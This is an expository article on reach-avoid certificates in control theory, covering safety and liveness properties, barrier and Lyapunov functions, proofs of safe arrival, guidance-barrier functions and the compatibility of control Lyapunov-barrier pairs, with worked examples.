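# Reach-avoid certificates: proving that a system stays safe and reaches its goal

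## Safety, progress and the reach-avoid problem

A reach-avoid certificate is a mathematical function that proves a controlled system will reach a set of goal states without entering a forbidden state on the way. The idea comes from control theory and program verification. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and spacecraft, often with a neural network as the controller.

A hospital delivery robot that must not touch a person, a wall or a closed door can obey these rules by never leaving its charging dock. A proof of its safety would be correct, but the robot would deliver nothing. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can usually stay safe by remaining at rest forever, and that it could reach its goals more easily if it were free to break the safety rules. The proof also needs to guarantee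 that the robot reaches the right ward in finitely many steps from every permitted starting position, and touches nothing forbidden until then. Robots that do try to move can also get stuck, because components that override unsafe commands can halt them short of the goal.

A precise version needs a few terms. The state x lists whatever matters for the system's future, for the robot perhaps its position, heading and speed. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step a control input u, such as a motor command, acts on the system, and the dynamics f give the next state:

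xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

A policy π sets the input based on the current state, uₜ = π(xₜ). Under a given policy, each starting state leads to exactly one run x₀, x₁, x₂, … The system must reach the target set T and never enter the unsafe set U. In continuous time, a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), replaces the step-by-step rule.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

The two parts of the robot's guarantee are different kinds of property. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and a statement that something must happen a liveness property. For example, it is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong output, and a liveness property that it stops at all. A program stuck in an endless loop satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property, much like the robot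 in its dock.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness, treating a property as the set of infinite runs that are acceptable. In a safety property, every unacceptable run has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. In a liveness property, every finite opening stretch has some continuation that makes the whole run acceptable. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference in terms of observation: a violation of a safety property can always be detected from a finite stretch of the run, while a violation of a liveness property never can. For example, a collision at step 40 proves that the run is unsafe, but a robot that has not reached its goal may still do so, however many steps have passed.

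The continuations in the liveness definition include all sequences of states, even those that the dynamics rule out. An engineer may know that a robot with a flat battery will never reach its goal, but the robot's run so far does not contradict "the robot eventually arrives" in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Their classification covers only requirements, and the dynamics become relevant when somebody tries to prove that a given system meets one.

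Reach-avoid combines the safety property that no unsafe state occurs before arrival at the target set with the liveness property that arrival eventually occurs. It is a case of the property that Alpern and Schneider call "Until", in which an event of type E₂ eventually happens and all events before it are of type E₁. Here E₂ means "the state lies in the target set" and E₁ means "the state is not unsafe". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so such a split is always possible. The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof shows that something stays the same, while a liveness proof shows that something cannot go on forever and is usually harder to find.

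Control theorists already knew safety and progress under other names. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) treat convergence to a resting point as a liveness property and confinement to a set as a safety property, and on that reading they argue that control theory had long neglected safety. Hsu and colleagues (2021) complained instead that liveness was neglected. The two complaints can both be fair, because Hsu and colleagues meant recent work on robot planning and learned controllers, whereas Ames and colleagues were looking back on a long tradition of stability theory.

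### The reach-avoid set

From which states is safe arrival possible at all? The reach-avoid set collects them. In discrete time the definition that Hsu and colleagues give becomes

RA = { x₀ : for some inputs u₀, u₁, … and some step n, xₙ ∈ T and xₖ ∉ U for every k ≤ n }

The condition k ≤ n includes the moment of arrival, so a target state that is also unsafe does not count. The condition does not restrict any step after n. Because the definition requires only that some inputs succeed, RA describes what the best possible control could achieve, and a particular policy may fail from a state inside it. A proof that a policy arrives safely from every state in a starting set does show that the starting set lies within RA.

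Hsu and colleagues explain why the reach-avoid set is not, in general, the overlap of two simpler sets, the safe set and the reach set. The safe set contains the states from which some control keeps the system out of U for ever. The reach set contains the states from which some control leads to T, even if the system passes through U on the way. Their overlap can include states that are not in the reach-avoid set and can leave out states that are.

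The intersection of the safe set and the reach set can be larger than the reach-avoid set, because the control that keeps the system safe may be incompatible with the control that reaches the target. For example, a robot stands on the left of three squares in a row. The middle square is unsafe, and the right square is the target. At each step the robot can stay where it is or move one square to the right. It remains safe forever if it never moves, and it reaches the target if it moves twice. The left square is therefore in both sets, but no control reaches the target safely, because the only route passes through the unsafe square.

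The overlap can also be too small, because a system that cannot stay safe forever may still reach the target before anything goes wrong. Suppose the target is in the middle, the pit is on the right, and a conveyor belt carries the robot one square to the right at every step, whatever its motors do. From the left square, the robot reaches the target at step 1 and the pit at step 2. The left square is therefore outside the safe set, but it belongs to the reach-avoid set because the robot reaches the target before touching anything unsafe.

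In Hsu and colleagues' test problem, a particle climbs at constant speed through a rectangle and can steer only sideways. Leaving the rectangle counts as failure. The particle eventually leaves through the top if it hasn't already left through a side, so its safe set is empty and so is the overlap, although it can reach the target box from many places. Their more practical example is a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection before reaching a point where conflicting traffic can see it. After that, the car may enter the intersection, as its trip requires.

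### Four requirements with similar names

For a robot on a conveyor belt that ends in a pit, a reach-avoid guarantee is true and of little comfort. Whoever wants the system to remain at the target, or to get there by noon, has to ask for something else. Four requirements appear side by side in the literature:

| Requirement | Condition on every run from the starting set | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
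| Reach-avoid | xₙ ∈ T for some n, and xₖ ∉ U for every k ≤ n | Everything after step n |
| Reach-avoid-stay | xₖ ∉ U for every k, and xₖ ∈ T for every k from some step onwards | How long the system takes |
| Stabilisation with safety | xₖ ∉ U for every k; the run converges to a resting point (or set), and runs that start close to it stay close | Whether the run ever hits the resting point exactly |
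| Reach-avoid before a deadline N | xₙ ∈ T for some n ≤ N, and xₖ ∉ U for every k ≤ n | Everything after step n |

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate*, warn that a certificate for the plain reach-avoid requirement does not prove that the system stays in the target or avoids the unsafe set after reaching it. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, define their task so that no unsafe state may occur at any time, but their central lemma covers the run only until it reaches the goal. This gap matters only if the controller keeps running after arrival, since the lemma does not cover its behaviour from then on.

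Edwards and colleagues distinguish two versions of the requirement to stay. The designer specifies either only the final set where the system must settle, or both a goal set and a larger final set that the system must not leave after reaching the goal. Parking a car is an example of the second version, because the car must reach the middle of the bay and then stay within the painted lines. Both versions let the car cross the lines and drive out again while it is still manoeuvring. The software tool in *Fossil 2.0* (2023) also handles reaching, avoiding and remaining, for both difference and differential equations.

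Stabilisation does not guarantee arrival. A system that halves its distance to a point at every step converges to the point but never reaches it, although it does get within any positive distance. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes the connection between stabilisation with safety and reach-avoid-stay precise for continuous time. If a system converges safely to a set from a closed and bounded set of starting states, then it satisfies reach-avoid-stay for every neighbourhood of that set. Conversely, suppose that a system satisfies reach-avoid-stay for a closed and bounded target under all disturbances up to some size δ. Then it also satisfies stabilisation with safety, for some set inside the target, under disturbances up to any size smaller than δ.

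Their example shows that this small loss is unavoidable. The system is ẋ = −x + x² + d, where the disturbance d may have any size up to 0.25. It starts between −1 and −0.9, the target runs from −0.25 to 0.5, and everything from 0.6 upwards is unsafe. Every run from these starting states enters the target and remains there. But under a constant disturbance of 0.25 the right-hand side equals (x − 0.5)², so a state just above 0.5 moves away from the target towards infinity. The target is therefore not stable, since stability would require runs that start close to it to stay close.

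A requirement to reach a goal becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. Any run that has not arrived by step 100 violates "arrive within 100 steps", so a finite run can refute the requirement, as Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety demands. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a guarantee of response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, while a guarantee of eventual response is a classic liveness property. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) add that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within k steps" for some k that they do not know, and that they often cannot accept a system whose waiting time has no bound.

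A later deadline can also add winning states, but never remove any. The reach-avoid set itself has no fixed deadline. It is the union of the winning sets for all N, so it may contain states that need a million steps. Methods that work with a fixed deadline may not work without one, and vice versa. *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018), which adds an opponent working against the controller, cites suitable equations for such games with a time limit and state constraints, but reports no earlier equations with continuous solutions for the same games without a time limit.

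### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Checking any of these requirements run by run is impossible when there are infinitely many starting states and runs have no fixed length. A certificate replaces this check with inequalities that involve only a state and its successor. There are two classical kinds of certificate, one for safety and one for convergence.

A barrier function B proves safety. In discrete time, with a policy π and two numbers β < α, it satisfies

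- B(x) ≤ β at every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state,
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ β whenever B(x) ≤ β.

The states with B(x) ≤ β form a sublevel set of B. The system starts inside this set, no step leads out of it, and it contains no unsafe state, so by induction the system is always safe. In continuous time, it is enough to check the edge of the set. Edwards and colleagues require B ≤ 0 at the start, B > 0 on the unsafe set, and a negative rate of change of B wherever B = 0. Ames and colleagues reverse the sign and write h(x) ≥ 0 for the safe states. For h to be a control barrier function, some input at each state must achieve ḣ ≥ −a(h), where a is a strictly increasing function with a(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge. The robot in its dock satisfies the last of the three discrete-time conditions without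 moving, because its B never changes.

A Lyapunov function V proves convergence to a resting point x\*. The usual picture is energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. The conditions are

- V(x\*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state,
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) at every state other than x\*.

In continuous time, a negative rate of change of V replaces the last line. These inequalities may hold only in a region around x\*, and the proof does not cover a run that leaves it. Edwards and colleagues therefore require a sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ β} that contains all the starting states and on which the inequalities hold. Since V only falls, a run that starts in this set stays in it. Strict decrease alone does not guarantee that the run reaches the target, because the decreases can shrink. In the halving example, V falls by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and always stays positive.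 A run reaches the target in finitely many steps if V is bounded below and V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε, for a fixed ε > 0, at the relevant states outside the target.

A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if one of its sublevel sets contains the starting states and no unsafe ones. Ames and colleagues consider this too strict, because it confines the system to every smaller sublevel set it enters, while safety requires only that it stay in the outermost one. A robot that patrols a room in a loop is safe, yet no function can fall at every step of a loop. For a given policy, one can instead find a barrier function and a Lyapunov function separately and use both. Edwards and colleagues do this for stabilisation with safety, because two separate functions are easier to find by computer. Combining them works because both functions describe the same runs. If each function shows only that a suitable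 input exists at every state, the input that lowers V may carry the system across the barrier. This is the same problem the robot has on the left-hand square, with the pit in front of it.

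## How one function proves safe arrival at a target

For a given policy, one function can do the work of both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function. Mandal and colleagues give the conditions for discrete time. A function V on the states is a reach-avoid certificate if some numbers β < α and ε > 0 satisfy

- the starting condition: V(x) ≤ β at every starting state,
- the unsafe-set condition: V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state,
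- the decrease condition: V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε at every state x outside T with V(x) ≤ β.

For the delivery robot, V could be the length of the shortest free route to the ward, with a very large value at every forbidden state. Then β is the length of the longest such route from any permitted starting position, and the decrease condition holds if every step shortens the remaining route by at least ε, say one centimetre.

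The starting condition gives the starting states low values, and the unsafe-set condition gives the unsafe states high ones. The decrease condition makes the value fall along a run until the run reaches the target. States with values strictly between β and α form a buffer. They are not unsafe, but no run from the starting set visits them before reaching the target. The buffer can be very thin. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and α = 1.00001 in their spacecraft experiments.

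The decrease condition excludes states with V(x) > β because most systems have states from which safe arrival is impossible, such as the bottom of a pit. If the condition had to hold at those states, no certificate could exist. V can take a value above β there, which exempts them.

### The proof, line by line

Take any starting state x₀ and follow its run.

1. The starting condition gives V(x₀) ≤ β.
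2. Suppose the run has not arrived by step k, and V(xₖ) ≤ β − kε. Then xₖ lies outside T and V(xₖ) ≤ β, so the decrease condition applies and V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ β − (k + 1)ε. By induction, V(xₖ) ≤ β − kε at every step up to and including arrival.
3. All these values are at most β, and β < α. By the unsafe-set condition, none of these states is unsafe.
4. Let m be a lower bound for V on the states outside T with V(x) ≤ β. If xₖ is still outside T, then m ≤ V(xₖ) ≤ β − kε, and therefore k ≤ (β − m)/ε. The run must arrive by the step after that.

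Line 3 is the safety part and line 4 the liveness part. Only line 4 needs V to have a lower bound, and it fails without one. Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in an endless corridor and moves one metre to the right at every step. The target is at −5, and every position from −10 leftwards is unsafe. The function V(x) = −x satisfies all three conditions with β = 0, α = 10 and ε = 1. The robot stays safe, but V has no lower bound, so it can keep decreasing for ever while the robot moves further from the target.

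In practice, the lower bound usually comes from compactness and continuity. A continuous function has a minimum on a compact (closed and bounded) set of states. A neural network with the usual activation functions is continuous, so it has a minimum on a closed, bounded box of states. Mandal and colleagues take the minimum ψ of V over all states and conclude that the run arrives within (β − ψ)/ε steps. The bound in line 4 can be tighter because m does not depend on the values of V inside the target.

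Mandal and colleagues also show that V does not have to decrease on the step that enters the target. Each step must either reduce V by at least ε or end in the target, and only finitely many such reductions can occur before arrival. Line 3 no longer covers the moment of arrival, so they check separately that no step leads into the unsafe set. The change makes certificates easier to train because V may take any value on the target.

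The proof assumes that the current state determines the next one. For random systems, certificates such as those in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) instead constrain the function's expected value at the next state.

### A worked example

In one example, the state is a single number x, and the next state is 0.8x. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1, the target is |x| ≤ 0.1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. A candidate certificate is V(x) = |x|.

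The largest value of V at the start is β = 1, and its smallest value on the unsafe set is α = 2. One step lowers V by |x| − 0.8|x| = 0.2|x|. Outside the target, |x| is greater than 0.1, so V falls by more than 0.02 and ε = 0.02 satisfies the decrease condition. All three conditions hold, so every run reaches the target safely.

The time bound uses m = 0.1. A state outside the target has a value strictly above 0.1, so line 4 gives 0.1 < 1 − 0.02k, or k < 45. The run can still be outside the target at step 44 but must have arrived by step 45. Using the minimum over all states, 0, would give a bound of 50 steps.

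Every run actually arrives within 11 steps. In the worst case, starting from x = 1, the state after n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.107 at step 10 and 0.086 at step 11. The bound of 45 is loose because the same ε must work for every state. V falls by 0.2 on the first step from x = 1 but by only slightly more than 0.02 near the target, and the proof uses the slowest rate for every step.

Choosing V(x) = ln|x| instead makes the bound on arrival time exact. Each step multiplies |x| by 0.8, so it lowers V by ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223 wherever the state is. The constants are now β = 0, α = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, ε ≈ 0.223 and m = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303. Line 4 gives k < 2.303/0.223 ≈ 10.3, so the run arrives by step 11, which is the true worst case. V has no lower bound near x = 0, but those states lie inside the target. To keep V finite everywhere, one can replace |x| by 0.08 wherever it is smaller, which leaves the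 values of V up to and including arrival unchanged.

The same idea works for any policy that arrives safely from every starting state within some number of steps N. Let V(x) be the number of steps remaining until safe arrival, and let V(x) = N + 1 wherever this number exceeds N or the run never arrives safely. Then β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1 satisfy all three conditions, and the time bound is exact. So a certificate always exists in this case, but finding this one requires already knowing how every run ends. It also jumps between whole numbers, whereas practical methods look for polynomials or neural networks. Edwards and colleagues use continuously differentiable certificates and do not guarantee that one exists whenever the requirement holds.

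A trained certificate can prove that a system reaches its target but give a time bound far too large to use. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ and give every target state the value −10, so their bound, (β − ψ)/ε, is at least 110 million steps. Their certified spacecraft controller has two layers of 20 neurons. In their simulations, controllers of similar size, with two layers of 16 or 32 neurons, docked after an average of 50 and 59 steps, respectively.

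### Why the decrease needs a fixed size

The halving system never reached its goal because the decreases of V shrank, but it did get arbitrarily close. With shrinking decreases, other systems do not even get close. Keep the starting set, the target, the unsafe set and V(x) = |x| from the example, but change the dynamics to

- next state = 0.8x if x ≤ 0.5,
- next state = 0.5 + 0.8(x − 0.5) if x > 0.5.

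A controller that switches between two rules at 0.5 could produce this behaviour. V falls at every state outside the target, by 0.2|x| up to 0.5 and by 0.2(x − 0.5) above it. But a run from x = 1 goes through 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756 and converges to 0.5 without ever reaching it. That point is well outside the target, and the decreases in V add up to only 0.5 over infinitely many steps. No fixed ε satisfies the decrease condition, because the decrease becomes arbitrarily small just above 0.5.

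This counterexample depends on the jump in the dynamics at 0.5. Suppose that V and the dynamics under the policy are continuous, and that V falls strictly on a compact set containing every state outside T with V(x) ≤ β. Then the size of the fall is continuous and positive on that set, so it has a positive minimum there, which can serve as ε. In the original example, the fall of 0.2|x| has its minimum over 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 at the edge of the target, which gives the 0.02. The set must include this edge, because otherwise the fall could shrink to zero as the state approaches the target.

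### The continuous-time form

In continuous time, the rate of change V̇ replaces the difference between two steps, and ε becomes a rate per unit of time. Edwards and colleagues start from a compact safe region S, with everything outside it unsafe and with the starting set and the target in its interior. In the notation used here, their conditions on a continuously differentiable V are

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state,
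- V(x) > β on the edge of S,
- V̇(x) ≤ −ε at every state of S outside T with V(x) ≤ β.

They fix β at 0 without loss of generality, because adding a constant to V does not affect its rate of change. The proof is similar. Until the run reaches the target, V is at most β − εt at time t, so the run cannot reach the edge of S, where V is above β. Because S is compact and V is continuous, V has a lower bound m on S, so the run reaches the target by time (β − m)/ε.

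High values on the edge are enough because a continuous run has to cross the edge to leave S. A discrete-time system can jump over the edge in one step, so its certificate needs high values on the whole unsafe set.

### Staying in the target

None of these conditions applies inside the target. If every state with |x| ≤ 0.1 in the scalar example jumped to 3, V(x) = |x| would still satisfy all three discrete-time conditions with the same numbers, but the system would enter the unsafe set one step after reaching the target.

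To make the system stay, V has to keep falling inside the target until it reaches a second, lower level c < β, and the states at or below c must form a trap. In discrete time it is enough that

- every state with V(x) ≤ c lies in T,
- V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ c whenever V(x) ≤ c,
- V falls by at least ε at every state with c < V(x) ≤ β, inside the target as well as outside.

The original scalar system satisfies these conditions with c = 0.1, because 0.8|x| is at most 0.1 whenever |x| is.

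Edwards and colleagues' continuous-time certificate for reach-avoid-stay adds two conditions to the earlier ones. V must be above c on the edge of the target, and V̇ ≤ −ε must hold at every target state where V ≥ c. The run may enter the target, leave it and return, but V keeps falling. V cannot drop to c outside the target, because the run would still have to enter the target across its edge, where V is above c. So V reaches c inside the target. After that, V stays at or below c, so the run cannot cross the edge to leave. The run also never enters the unsafe set.

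The designer cannot choose the shape of this trap in advance, because it depends on the V that the computer finds. When the goal set and a larger final set are both fixed beforehand, as in the parking example, Edwards and colleagues combine an ordinary reach-avoid certificate with a barrier function. The barrier function has the goal set as its starting set and the edge of the final set as its unsafe set, so it guarantees that the run stays inside the final set after reaching the goal set.

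Proving that a system also stays in its target can take little extra computing time. On a system with two state variables, Edwards and colleagues' software took 1.8 seconds on average to find a plain reach-avoid certificate and 1.3 seconds to find a reach-avoid-stay certificate for the same sets. On a system with three variables, the averages were 14 and 27 seconds. The version with two fixed sets took 25 seconds on the two-variable system, but the software also had to find two functions and cover a larger starting set, so the stricter requirement alone does not account for the extra time.

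### Guidance-barrier functions

Some published conditions require V to fall at every safe state outside the target, whatever the value of V. Xue, Zhan and colleagues (2022) object in *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* that this rules out any system with an equilibrium (a resting point) among those states, because V cannot fall at an equilibrium.

An insect population of size x ≥ 0 follows ẋ = x² − x. It dies out if it starts below 1, stays constant at 1, and grows without bound if it starts above 1. The target is x ≤ 0.1 and the unsafe set is x ≥ 2. No V can strictly decrease at x = 1, so the stricter conditions fail even if the population always starts below 0.8. If V must decrease only where V(x) ≤ β, then V(x) = x works for those starting states, with β = 0.8 and ε = 0.09. But no single certificate of this kind can cover all starting states below 1. The time to reach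 the target grows without bound as the starting size approaches 1, while a fixed ε and a lower bound on V would imply a single time limit for all of them.

Xue and colleagues' exponential guidance-barrier functions drop the fixed ε. Written with a function h that is positive on the good side, the conditions are

- h(x) > 0 at every starting state,
- h(x) ≤ 0 on the edge of the safe region,
- ḣ(x) ≥ λh(x) at every safe state outside the target and on the target's edge, for some λ > 0.

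Where h is positive, it must grow at least in proportion to its own size. Where h is zero or negative, it may stay constant or even fall, so equilibria can lie there. Until a run from x₀ reaches the target, h is at least h(x₀)e^(λt) at time t. It therefore stays positive, and the run cannot reach the edge of the safe region. On a bounded region h also has a maximum M, so it cannot grow forever, and the run must reach the target no later than time ln(M/h(x₀))/λ.

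For the insects, let h(x) = (1 − x)² for x below 1 and h(x) = 0 for x at or above 1. Below 1, h changes at the rate ḣ = 2x·h, which is at least 0.2h outside the target, so λ = 0.2 works. This single function proves safe arrival from every starting size below 1. From x = 0.8 it gives a time bound of about 15, while the true time is about 3.6. The bound grows without limit as the starting size approaches 1.

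The logarithm from the scalar example relates guidance-barrier functions to ordinary certificates. If ḣ ≥ λh and h is positive, then V = −ln h falls at a rate of at least λ. V is therefore a reach-avoid certificate with ε = λ on any starting set where h stays above some positive number. A guidance-barrier function doesn't need the fixed starting level β because −ln h tends to infinity as h approaches zero.

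*Reach-avoid Controllers Synthesis for Safety Critical Systems* (Xue, 2023) extends the idea to systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. The safe set is exactly where h is positive, and at each safe state outside the target, some input must achieve ḣ ≥ λh. Any controller that always chooses such inputs, and whose output changes at most in proportion to changes in the state, reaches the target safely. Because one inequality covers both safety and progress, the two requirements cannot conflict when the controller chooses an input.

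The inequality ḣ ≥ λh proves arrival as well as safety only if λ is positive. With a negative λ, it is a case of the control barrier condition ḣ ≥ −a(h), which proves only safety. With λ = 0, the system could circle forever at a constant value of h without reaching the target. Xue notes that a smaller positive λ makes the condition easier to satisfy but advises against very small values because of numerical errors. If the safe set includes its edge, where h = 0, the inequality must be strict, because a run on the edge could otherwise stay there.

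The drawback is that h must never fall on the way to the target. A car that has to pass close to a wall to reach its parking bay may break this rule while driving safely. Xue therefore adds two weaker conditions. The "asymptotic" one still prevents h from falling below any level it has reached, but the "lax" one only keeps the system inside the safe set until it arrives, which leaves more inputs to choose from.

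*Controlled Reach-avoid Set Computation for Discrete-time Polynomial Systems via Convex Optimization*, by Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), gives a discrete-time version. A bounded, continuous function v must grow by a factor of at least λ > 1 at every step from a safe state outside the target. It must also be at most 0 at every unsafe state that the system can reach from a safe state in one step, because the system can cross the boundary of the safe set without landing on it. Every safe state with v(x) > 0 then belongs to the reach-avoid set.

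In the scalar example, v(x) = 1/|x| − 1/2 satisfies these conditions with λ = 1.25, if we again replace |x| with 0.08 wherever |x| is smaller. This function is positive for all |x| < 2, so it proves safe arrival from every safe state, including those outside the original starting set. For runs that start with |x| ≤ 1, it proves arrival within 14 steps. For a fixed policy, the growth condition is also linear in v, which makes guidance-barrier functions well suited to convex optimisation. The decrease condition, by contrast, applies only where V(x) ≤ β, so it depends on the unknown V.

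## Control Lyapunov-barrier functions

A designer who has not yet chosen a policy often starts with two functions, one for convergence and one for safety, and computes the input from both while the system runs. The system is usually continuous-time and linear in the input, ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u. The convergence function is a control Lyapunov function V, whose rate of change V̇(x, u) depends on both the state and the input. V has the same signs as a Lyapunov function, but at each state other than the goal, only some input has to make V̇(x, u) negative. The safety function is a control barrier function h, for which some input achieves ḣ(x, u) ≥ −a(h(x)) at each safe state.

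Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, combine the two in a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. At each state x, the program chooses an input u and a number σ, called the slack:

minimise |u|² + ρσ²

subject to

- V̇(x, u) ≤ −λV(x) + σ,
- ḣ(x, u) ≥ −a(h(x)).

The constant λ > 0 sets how fast V should fall, and ρ > 0 is the penalty weight on the slack σ. Only the Lyapunov constraint contains slack. If progress and safety conflict, the solution has a large σ, and V may stay constant or rise. The relaxation therefore preserves the safety guarantee but not the convergence guarantee.

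Xu and colleagues show that the program always has a solution if the input can influence h at every state. At states where some input û satisfies both constraints without slack, σ² is at most |û|²/ρ, so a large penalty weight ρ keeps the loss of progress small. The bound does not apply at other states.

One example is adaptive cruise control. The safety condition keeps a car at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, and the Lyapunov function V measures how far the following car's speed is from a preferred 22 metres per second. In simulation, the following car accelerates almost to its preferred speed and then slows to match the car in front. V never settles at zero, which is what a driver behind slower traffic would want, but a delivery robot that stops short of its goal has failed its task.

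### Standstill at an obstacle

In one example, the state x is a point in the plane and its velocity is the input, so ẋ = u. The goal is the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The barrier function h(x) = |x − (2, 0)|² − 1 is zero on the edge of the disc. The preferred velocity is −x, which points at the goal, and a safety filter replaces it with the closest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition.

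At (3, 0), on the far side of the disc, the preferred velocity is (−3, 0). Since h = 0 there, the barrier condition is 2u₁ ≥ 0. The closest permitted velocity is (0, 0), so the point stops and stays there. The full quadratic program gives the same result. With V(x) = |x|²/2, its first constraint at (3, 0) is 3u₁ ≤ −4.5λ + σ. The optimal solution with u₁ ≥ 0 is u = 0 and σ = 4.5λ, whatever the penalty on slack.

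With the filter, only starts on the axis behind the disc end in this standstill. To see why, describe the point by its distance R from the centre of the disc and its angle θ from the positive horizontal axis. The filter can only change the part of the velocity that points towards or away from the centre. The sideways part of −x is 2 sin θ, which gives

θ̇ = 2 sin θ / R.

From any start above the axis, θ is positive and grows towards 180°, the direction of the goal. Paths that start below the axis are mirror images of these. A point that touches the disc slides along its edge until θ = 120°, where the straight line to the goal no longer passes through the disc. This slide takes about 2.6 time units from a point on the edge 1° from the axis, and about 9.6 from a millionth of a degree. The slide time has no upper limit, so no single bound on the arrival time holds for all starts off the axis.

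A flat wall is much worse than the disc. If the obstacle is a rectangle that extends from 1 to 3 horizontally and from −5 to 5 vertically, the preferred velocity at a point (3, y) on its right-hand face is (−3, −y). The filter removes the horizontal part and leaves (0, −y), so every run that touches this face slides towards (3, 0) and stays there. This happens because (3, 0) is the point on the face nearest the goal. On the edge of the disc it is the furthest point, so any small displacement lets the robot slide closer to the goal.

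With this preferred velocity, a filter stops the system at the point furthest from the goal on any bounded, smooth obstacle that does not contain the goal. The preferred velocity there points straight into the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2021) proved more generally that quadratic programs combining the two kinds of function can create equilibria other than the goal, particularly on the edge of the unsafe set, and that some of these are stable. This can happen even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, add that the region from which the system provably converges under such programs, if there is one, is often much smaller than the certified safe region.

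### Compatible pairs

The standstill occurs because no input at (3, 0) satisfies both conditions. V falls only if u₁ < 0, while the barrier condition requires u₁ ≥ 0. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, define the property that is missing here. Let w be a function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and that sets how fast V must fall. The pair V, h is compatible at a safe state x if a single input u satisfies both

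- V̇(x, u) ≤ −w(x),
- ḣ(x, u) ≥ −a(h(x)).

A pair of control Lyapunov and control barrier functions is strictly compatible at x if a single input satisfies both functions' conditions as strict inequalities. The pair is compatible on the safe set if it is compatible at every safe state, and strictly compatible on the safe set if it is strictly compatible at every safe state except the goal.

At every point on the face of the wall except (3, 0), V can decrease without violating the barrier condition, but every run along that face ends at (3, 0). A system can also have a control Lyapunov function and a control barrier function but no strictly compatible pair, as a counterexample by Mestres and Cortés shows.

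Strict compatibility can tolerate small modeling errors. *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty* (Mestres and Cortes, 2023) considers a designer who knows the dynamics and both functions only approximately. The conditions must then include a worst-case allowance for error, which grows with the size of the input. If some input of known size satisfies the original conditions with a margin, and the errors are small enough compared with that margin, the tightened conditions are still compatible. For systems in which the input enters linearly, strict compatibility also guarantees a smooth controller that keeps the system safe and makes it converge, which compatibility alone does not guarantee in general.

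A weaker form of strict compatibility is often enough. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) requires some input to lower V at every state other than the goal. On the edge of the safe set, a single input must both lower V and raise h. Requiring h to rise only on the edge is enough for safety in continuous time.

### One function for both requirements

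If a single function covers both requirements, the controller has only one inequality to satisfy. Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed a control Lyapunov-barrier function of this kind in 2016. In the form that Mestres and Cortés restate, it is a continuously differentiable function W with a lower bound and with bounded, closed sublevel sets. It satisfies four conditions:

- W(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
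- W(x) ≤ 0 at some state,
- the safe states with W(x) > 0 keep clear of the unsafe set, so that not even their edges touch,
- at every safe state other than the goal, some input makes Ẇ(x, u) negative.

A run that starts at a safe state with W ≤ 0 stays safe because W keeps falling. A run that starts at a safe state with W > 0 also stays safe. The third condition separates these states from the unsafe set, so the run would have to pass through states with W ≤ 0 to become unsafe, and it cannot leave those states once it enters them.

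The definition also comes with a ready-made controller. Sontag's universal formula, which control theorists already used with Lyapunov functions, turns W into an explicit input. Write p for ∇W·f, the part of Ẇ that does not depend on the input, and q for ∇W·G, the row of coefficients that multiplies the input. The formula sets u = 0 where q = 0, and elsewhere

u = −(p + √(p² + |q|⁴)) qᵀ / |q|².

Substituting this into Ẇ = p + qu gives Ẇ = −√(p² + |q|⁴), which is negative. Where q = 0, the fourth condition makes p negative. The method was therefore supposed to give a safe, convergent controller without solving an optimisation problem at every step.

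In a 2020 comment, Braun and Kellett objected that such a function can exist only under severe restrictions. Wang and Krstić (2026) report in *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs* that Braun and Kellett also showed that some assumptions behind the original construction cannot hold as stated. Mestres and Cortés draw on this and related work to show that no control Lyapunov-barrier function exists if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as the disc. No strictly compatible pair exists in that case either.

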